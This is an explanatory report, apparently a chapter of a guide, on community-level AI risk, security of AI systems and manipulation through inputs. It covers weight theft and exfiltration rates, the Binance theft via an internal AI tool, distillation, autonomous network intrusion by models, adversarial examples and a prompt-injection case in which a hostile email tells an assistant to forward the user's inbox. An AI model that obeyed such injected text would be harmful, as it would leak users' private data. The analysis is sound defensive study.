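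The British limit is also weaker than its wording suggests. HSE told inspectors not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based", meaning the possible death toll was high but each person's own risk was not. HSE expected operators to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. In the version of the example where any town could be struck, a British inspector following that policy might have had no power to demand more.

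### How a shared model makes failures coincide

These limits apply to one site at a time, which works if sites fail independently. Suppose there are M sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. If the accidents are independent, bad luck at one site usually coincides with good luck at others, and the standard deviation of the national death toll, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, is about

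n × √(M × p)

If a single fault makes every site fail together, the standard deviation is about

M × n × √p

TU Delft shows that the Dutch limit for each site follows from a national limit on the sum of expected deaths and three standard deviations, assuming 1,000 independent sites. If all 1,000 failed together, meeting the same national limit would require each site's accident probability to be about 1,000 times lower. A thousand hospitals that use the same dosing model could fail together if an update to the model can introduce the same error at all of them at once.

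Buying models from different companies may reduce shared failures less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is substantially greater among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, also found that capable models fail together, but its results on developers differ. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. It is unclear whether this holds outside finance.

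The strongest evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers screened applicants with algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. The researchers counted these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants rarely look beyond the recommended ones.

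Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but the researchers' baseline used each position's actual rate, and the excess was still statistically significant for every number of applications.

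To test whether these applicants were unsuited to all of the jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was unacceptable everywhere. When the researchers simulated people applying to a realistic range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

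Bommasani and colleagues also compared their data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to independent. This is weaker support than it appears, because the experimenters designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ways any employer would notice.

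Concern about shared algorithms also faces a philosophical objection. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs and applicants is fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm. With three candidates and two jobs, one person always misses out. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate rejected by one employer may be hired by the next, because the first employer's favourite is no longer available. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in ninety.

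This is a good argument about jobs, but it does not carry over to physical safety, because the number of patients injured by bad dosing advice is not fixed. If each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of buying a dangerously flawed model, one hospital on average will have such a model, whether they all buy the same one or choose independently. But the chance that all 100 have a flawed model, leaving patients no unaffected hospital to go to, is 1% if they share a model and practically zero if they choose independently.

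### When everyone has their own agent

Communities can also suffer when agents serve their own users well but compete for something that everyone needs. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five models. Each scenario compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which every user had a separate agent. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other.

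| Setting | What the users share | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget for AI use | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |
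| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice as often | About half as often |

The reasons differed between settings. In research computing, many agents in large groups never acted. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the personal assistant setting, users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often placed it before the request entered its context.

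The clinic is the closest of the four to a safety case. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move someone with a routine appointment, who might never have contacted the clinic's AI. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, which was considerate to the routine patient but meant the urgent patient missed a medical deadline. When all the facts arrived in one call, the gap between teams and single agents almost disappeared for three of the five models. Letting agents message each other did not reliably help, and Opus 5's teams did better without messaging.

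Better instructions removed the clinic problem. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, success for Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, so the separate agents were capable of doing the job. Outside a simulation, however, there may be no one with the authority to instruct every user's agent, and rival users may not want to share one agent. A single agent would also bring back the risk of a common failure, because one misreading of the calendar could affect every patient.

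Variety among agents can help even when their average behaviour stays the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between shared resources to complete eight jobs. The researchers gave agents in some groups the same number and agents in others different numbers. With one model, Sol, agents requested the main resource about equally often in both conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216. Yet 9 of the 24 groups with different numbers finished all eight jobs and none of the groups with the same number did, a difference that testing each agent alone would not have revealed.

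### How authorities assess communities in practice

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers fall outside it, so a company using a hiring model like those of pymetrics would usually not need an assessment. Article 27 also exempts AI in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, which other EU laws regulate, although a failure there could injure people across a whole town.

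In an Article 27 assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It identifies the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. It also describes its arrangements for human oversight, its plan for dealing with harm, and how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, and it must update the assessment if the facts change. Article 27 sets no metric and no maximum level of harm. The Act's preamble suggests consulting representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but the article does not require it. The authority does not have to approve the assessment before the system goes into use, though under other articles it can order an operator to correct or withdraw a dangerous system.

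No organisation has yet had to complete one of these assessments. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that the 2026 amendments postponed most duties for the listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

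In the United States, OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to first decide whether an AI use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. If so, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and an official formally accepts the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal decisions.

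The memorandum tells agencies to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. The Biden administration's earlier memorandum required them to consult affected communities about AI that affects people's rights. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Neither the US nor the EU rules let the people affected veto a deployment.

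### Whether assessments change decisions

There is little evidence that they do. The most relevant case is probably New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

Even an honest audit can miss discrimination when it pools data. US guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination. In the pooled pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above that threshold. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below four-fifths in 10.6% of positions, and those positions received about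 a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. New York's guidance allows a vendor to pool data from several employers for an audit, which could hide this pattern.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar make a related criticism of averages in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026). They argue that laws give auditors limited guidance on what to measure, and that an audit grade should reflect the worst result found. They work for a company that sells audits, but the pymetrics figures support their criticism of averages.

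Assessments may do more good than these results suggest. An agency that abandons a bad project halfway through its assessment may leave no public record, so researchers mostly see the systems that went ahead. Early assessments also cost less to act on. HSE makes this point about housing near chemical plants, where refusing permission for new homes costs relatively little compared with making changes once people live there.

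### Who should set the limit

The choice of community can decide the result of an assessment. The water system's risk is 1 in 200 for the town's residents but 1 in 500,000 when averaged over the country. In NIST's framework, the organisation deploying the system often chooses which figure counts. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and it asks organisations to set a reasonable tolerance where no established guidelines exist. This definition is awkward for community harm because the town bears most of the risk the company takes in pursuing its objectives.

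Supporters of expert thresholds argue that local preferences cannot settle the matter. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, a guide for the process industries, notes that one group may benefit from a plant while another is exposed to its dangers. It therefore favours a public standard, which in Britain Parliament sets with the help of experts and consultation. A common standard also protects towns with little political influence, because if every community could refuse a hazard, companies would tend to put hazards where people were least able to object. Also, few residents have any experience that would help them judge an event that happens once in 5,000 years.

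One argument for letting affected people decide is that the existing thresholds rest on judgments about particular cases. HSE's figure of 50 deaths reflects what ministers were willing to accept at one industrial complex, and HSE warns that it may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Whether the figure suits an AI system is even less clear. HSE acknowledges that there are no agreed weights for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, and an engineer has no special authority on that question. Affected people may also know about losses that an outside assessor would overlook, such as the closure of a town's only clinic.

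In a document on nuclear risk, HSE said the public should have an accurate account of major industrial risks. It disagreed with some experts who believed that most people find risk figures too difficult or simply want to hear that there is no risk. An early draft of NIST's AI framework went further and listed affected communities among those who should take part in managing risk, depending on the application.

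The most defensible arrangement is for experts to estimate how often a failure will happen and how many people it will hurt, while affected people have a strong say in which groups an assessment examines and which losses it counts. Limits on individual risk should apply whatever a majority prefers, since a country of 50 million could outvote a town of 20,000. An elected government can settle the remaining disagreements, as ministers did for Canvey Island. Settling them is much harder when hospitals in fifty countries use the same model, and the company that sells it may end up deciding by default how much risk is acceptable.

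## Security against unauthorised access

An estimate of how often a hospital's dosing model will harm patients assumes that nobody has broken in and changed the model. Security engineers try to make that assumption true by keeping out people who have no permission and stopping people who have some permission from going beyond it. A ward clerk who is allowed to look up appointment times but uses the same login to read psychiatric notes has gained unauthorised access, even though her password is genuine.

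### What an intruder gains

| Asset | What an intruder gains | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of the model, free of the owner's filters, monitoring and charges | Very little; nobody can recall a copy |
| Training data | Private records, or material that a competitor would pay for | Warn the people concerned |
| User data | Whatever people told the system, such as symptoms or business plans | Warn the people concerned |
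| Instructions | The operator's rules and, with permission to edit, control over every conversation | Restore an earlier version |
| An agent's tools and credentials | The power to act as the agent, for example by ordering drugs or moving money | Revoke the credentials; some actions will be irreversible |

The theft of a model's weights is the hardest loss to repair. The provider of a hosted model can block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the provider can do neither, and can train it further so that it stops refusing requests.

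An operator normally steers a language model with a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Anyone who can edit this text can change the system's behaviour for every user at once without altering the weights, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts.

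Developers also need to protect the techniques that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, identifies 44 ways to steal them. Securing files is not enough to protect these techniques, because they are spread across code, messages and people's heads, and a spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

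### The controls, from the login page to the staff

Authentication establishes who is requesting access and is the first control an intruder meets. A password shows that someone knows a secret. A hardware key is stronger because it responds to a new challenge tied to the genuine website, so an attacker with a fake login page cannot reuse the response. Programs also need identities. In an outline of security controls for AI, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training pipeline, model-running service and monitoring agent its own identity. Authentication does not help much once an attacker controls an employee's computer, because the employee has already logged in.

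Authorisation determines what an identified person or program may do. Under the principle of least privilege, each should have only the access its job requires. If the hospital's agent can open the records of all 200,000 patients, one hijacking exposes them all. Restricting the agent to the records of the 30 patients on its ward reduces the exposure to those 30. ETSI requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission.

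Least privilege does not prevent misuse of the remaining permissions, and agents make such misuse easier. For example, a patient might ask the portal's assistant for test results but give someone else's patient number. If the assistant queries the database with its own broad permissions, the database returns the other person's results. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, and the usual remedy is to run each request with the patient's permissions instead of the assistant's. An attacker may also steer an agent through text the agent reads, which requires other defences.

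Network separation limits how far an intruder can move. Engineers divide the network into zones and permit only listed connections between them. ETSI requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, and it requires that non-public training data stay within the training and development environments. But a model that serves the public needs an outside connection, and an attacker can try to send the model's weights out through that connection.

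The size of the weights helps the defender here. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes. The time needed to copy it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

T = S / r

A gigabit connection carries 125 million bytes per second, so a thief could copy one terabyte of model weights over it in a little over two hours. If the connection out of the secure zone carries only 100,000 bytes per second, the theft takes about 116 days, and the owner has a decent chance of noticing. The slower connection can still serve several hundred users at once because text is small. But a very large service needs many such connections, and a thief who controls 100 of them could finish in little more than a day. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits of this kind around its weights.

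Encryption at rest scrambles stored files so that only someone with the key can read them. This protects a model's weights if a disk is stolen, but not while the model is running, because the weights must then be held unencrypted in memory, where an administrator of the machine could copy them.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use by encrypting it. The processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and blocks access to it from everything else on the machine, including the administrator's tools. To obtain the decryption key for a model's weights, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The model owner's key server sends the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a list of approved software. The owner must still trust the manufacturer and the approved software, since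 a bug in that software could leak the weights. Attackers with physical access to the chip have also found ways around such protections.

The December 2026 "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" reports that unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Logins, encrypted weights and the chip's signature all depend on cryptography, so operators should find out which algorithms they use and plan an early move to the newer standards.

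Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. They slow down password guessing, and ETSI cites limiting access to a model as an example of how to hinder reverse engineering. An attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

Logs record who did what, so that staff can detect an intrusion or reconstruct it later. Finding the intruder in the log is difficult. Suppose a hospital's systems record a million actions a day, one of them an intruder's, and an automatic detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Even if the detector always flags the intruder, staff get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. ETSI requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. This is a weak point in the standard, because operators can't detect an intrusion from logs they don't analyse.

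The measures described so far can fail against someone the organisation trusts. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists bribery, extortion and placing job candidates among the ways to attack an AI company. Companies respond by running background checks, dividing duties, and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions such as copying model weights.

A short calculation shows how much the two-person rule could help. Suppose 100 employees can approve a copy, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does is

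1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The chance that at least two do is about 0.5%, so the rule cuts the risk roughly twentyfold. The rule helps less if the second person approves requests without checking them, or if one attacker takes over two people's computers.

### The Binance theft

In the October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers took over two people's systems and used one of the company's own AI tools.

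*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), an account of the company's incident report, describes an attack that took five months to prepare. In June an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, posing as an invented company, they put another engineer, who was looking for a new job, through several rounds of interviews and got him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four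 minutes before moving on to others.

Constantin does not say what permissions the AI tool held, so it is unclear whether the tool could itself reach the developers' systems or only helped the attackers find a way in. If the tool had standing access to colleagues' machines, least privilege would have been the obvious fix. If it only answered questions about the company's systems, Binance would have had to restrict what it could look up. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" (November 2026) that the company's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

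The definition of unauthorised access fits the case well. The attackers used genuine credentials, but Binance had given those credentials to its engineers, not to the attackers. A system that checks only whether a credential is valid cannot distinguish an attacker from an engineer.

Protecting secrets was not enough either. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. The thieves did not need the keys if the signing service would use them on their behalf. Similarly, an intruder who can send unlimited requests to an AI model may get most of what he wants while the weights stay encrypted. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. That shuts out an intruder who relies on those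 credentials but does not reverse withdrawals already made. About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation is a harder test of the definition. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects the answers. He then trains his own model, the student, to make those answers more probable. In the simplest version, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

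L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where N is the number of questions and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer yᵢ when it receives question xᵢ. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities, although the teacher's weights never leave the provider's computers.

It is hard to prevent someone from copying a model by collecting its answers through rate limits, because the copier can use many accounts. If each account is limited to 1,000 answers a day, collecting 10 million would take one account about 27 years, but 1,000 accounts would need only ten days. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000, far less than developing a leading model.

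On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms..." (September 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters, in "China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals..." (November 2026), cites an unnamed US official as saying the US government regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

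The American companies' complaint is about consent: OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The Chinese officials are right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal. But developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, which does not raise the same issue of consent.

Whether distillation counts as unauthorised access depends on how the copier obtained access. A customer who registers honestly, pays, and later trains a rival model on the answers has broken a contract, but the provider permitted every query. A copier who opens thousands of accounts under false names to get past a limit or a ban has exceeded the permission given, which is unauthorised access. The distinction matters because access controls can work only against the second kind of conduct. Against a customer who registered honestly,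 a provider can look for suspicious patterns of questions or reveal less in each answer, for instance by withholding the model's intermediate reasoning, but this makes the product less useful to everybody else.

### RAND's five security levels

How strong the controls should be depends on who is likely to attack. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024) defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop from stealing its weights.

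| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state institution on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
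| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report identifies 38 ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The scale is useful because it measures results, so a developer could install a hundred controls and still be at SL1 if an amateur can find the one gap left open. But the scale covers only weights, so a high level doesn't show how well the developer protects its users' conversations.

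There is little evidence about the security levels that developers have reached. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies do not publicly state their level. It also says that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but predicts that developers would move them into data centres. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that target the company specifically. That aim corresponds roughly to SL3, but it is not a test result.

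There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has reached SL4 or SL5. The requirements for SL5 are not yet final, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first revision, with updates expected. Nevo argues that market forces alone will not produce enough security, despite companies' strong incentives to guard their intellectual property. This is plausible, since a company whose weights are stolen bears the commercial loss, but much of the harm from the thief's use of them falls on other people.

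### A cheaper attacker

RAND's table is based on the assumption that skilled attacks need skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. Recent tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute cast doubt on that assumption.

The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported at the time. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero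 Energy* (2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The sample is also small. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about 5% of the time.

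A much lower success rate would still be worrying at this price. If active defenders cut it to 5%, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of about $3,400. This assumes that failed attempts carry no penalty, and defenders can make the most difference by changing that. If the first failure alerts them and they close the route, later attempts become harder.

A budget of $168 would put the attacker in the lowest row of RAND's table, yet the models did work that would normally require a professional. An attacker's budget and headcount have therefore become poor guides to what it can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. That suggests the most capable states still have an advantage, while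 less skilled attackers are catching up with professionals.

Safeguards on hosted models delay this change but do not prevent it, because people can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months. It later measured smaller gaps, but cautions that these do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

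### Two catalogues of requirements

An organisation that wants to turn these controls into a list of duties can consult two main catalogues, of which only the European one is finished.

NIST publishes a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use. It is now writing "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to AI. They are meant to cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, carries the new name NIST adopted on 20 October 2026. On that date, the page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and the January 2026 outline for predictive AI, but no full public draft. NIST had planned to release the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources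 allow. The volume on agents is last in the planned order, which is unfortunate because organisations are adopting agents quickly.

The outline gives a fair idea of what the overlays will add. It assumes that an organisation already applies NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. That set includes least privilege, which the outline explicitly extends to AI agents and other software. The outline also adds a specific control to stop data from leaving the network, which the standard set lacks, and tests for whether an attacker can extract training data through the model's answers.

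ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it or publish their own version. It contains 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal, and assigns duties to developers, system operators, and the "data custodians" who control the data. The standard took effect in Estonia on 31 December 2025. The Estonian listing, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation, so a company that follows the standard should not assume that it has satisfied Article 15 of the AI Act.

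| Question | NIST overlays | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Outline for one of five uses; no full draft listed on 20 October | Adopted; deadline for national endorsement has passed |
| Access for agents | Least privilege, with separate identities to consider | Only the permissions needed, each with a risk assessment |
| Theft of weights | A control against data leaving the network; a volume for developers to come | "Proportionate" protections where weights could be confidential |
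| Copying through queries | Monitoring for attempts to extract information about the model | Controls on outside access, such as rate limits |
| Logs | Automated analysis in real time | Logging required; analysis recommended |

An organisation that needs requirements today should start with ETSI's, and one that already uses SP 800-53 can apply most of the controls in NIST's outline without waiting for the overlay. Neither catalogue specifies what kind of attacker the defences must stop. ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk, so a small clinic and a leading AI developer could both comply with defences of very different strength. A hospital that buys a dosing system can use its contract to name the kind of attacker the supplier must be able to keep out and to require an independent test.

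## Manipulation through inputs, and the defences against it

Manipulation means making an AI system behave as an attacker wants by shaping what it learns from or reads. For example, a hospital publishes its email address so that patients can write to it. If an AI assistant reads that mail, any stranger can reach the assistant by sending a message. Passwords and separate networks do not stop this, because the attacker uses a channel that the owner opened on purpose.

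Manipulation also differs from misuse by the system's own user. A user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon is steering it with text too, but researchers call this a jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) separates the two by whose intentions the attack defeats, which are the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in manipulation by an outsider. The techniques overlap, but the remedies differ. A provider can close the account of a user who misuses a model, but closing a manipulated user's account would punish the victim. Because a manipulated user has an interest in stopping the attack, the system can also ask them to confirm a suspicious action.

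### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model produce a wrong output. Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide from scans whether an operation is justified. A dishonest clinic could make the model classify a healthy patient's scan as diseased by changing its pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice. The insurer cannot stop accepting scans from clinics, because it needs them to assess claims.

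Let x be the image, written as a list of numbers, and y its correct label. Let f be the model and L its loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. The attacker looks for the change d that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

A common limit for small photographs is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use.

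A simple model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose the model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ, and reports disease when the total is high enough. To raise the total, the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds

ε × Σ|wᵢ|

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If a model multiplies each input by a weight of size 0.1 and adds up the results, an attacker can raise the total by about 9.6 by changing every input by about 0.031 in the direction that increases it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by 0.17, about 55 times less. A model can therefore cope well with noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

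Real networks are more complicated, but over such short distances many behave almost like this simple model. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the best direction, which is another reason to protect them. An attacker without the weights can query the model repeatedly, or build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The standard answer is to train the model on the attacks. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

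min over θ of the average of [ max over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

For each training image, the algorithm calculates how the loss depends on every pixel, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. It repeats this several times and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. With ten such steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

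Adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still gets right under attack.

| Image collection | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
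| CIFAR-10: small photographs, ten classes | 8 | 82–94% | 27–64% |
| ImageNet: larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4 | 50–84% | 26–64% |

Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy could come from the architecture, but *VanillaBench* finds that robust models have substantially lower ordinary accuracy even than ordinarily trained models with the same architecture. The robust accuracy figures are upper bounds, because an attack stronger than AutoAttack could lower them.

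Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists in 33rd place a method from 2020 that scores 88.25% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 60.04% under attack. Suppose an ordinary model scores 95% and 0%. If a share q of images is hostile, the two models get the same number right when

(1 − q) × 95 = (1 − q) × 88.25 + q × 60.04

This gives q ≈ 10%. Below that share, the adversarially trained model makes more mistakes overall, although it may still be the better choice if the mistakes an attacker causes are much more expensive. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a study of this trade-off, ranks training methods by the simple average of ordinary and robust accuracy. That amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are hostile, which would be an unusually high share for an insurer.

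The formula also depends on a limit ε, which has no obvious equivalent for text. A hostile email can be as long as the attacker likes, and nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a request.

### A hostile email

Prompt injection can reach a model through anything it reads, including ordinary email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks her assistant to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The tasks are to summarise her recent messages and post the summary to her account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The assistant finds the email, looks up her Slack name and reads her latest 20 emails. One of them, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

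If the model follows that instruction, the assistant sends off the contents of the inbox, posts the summary and reports that it has finished. The user gets the summary she asked for and may never notice that her emails were sent too. The attacker needs only her email address, and no access control fails because the assistant has her permission to read and send mail.

The underlying weakness is that a language model receives everything as one stream. Software joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the emails into a single sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, and so on, and the model calculates

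p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. Markers in the sequence show where each part begins, and developers train models to give more weight to some parts than to others. But this is a learned tendency. Nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in an email from affecting the output in the same way as a sentence from the user.

Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. A database can prevent this by setting the structure of a command before it inserts the user's text, because its language has a strict grammar that separates commands from values. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this defence does not transfer to language models because English has no such grammar.

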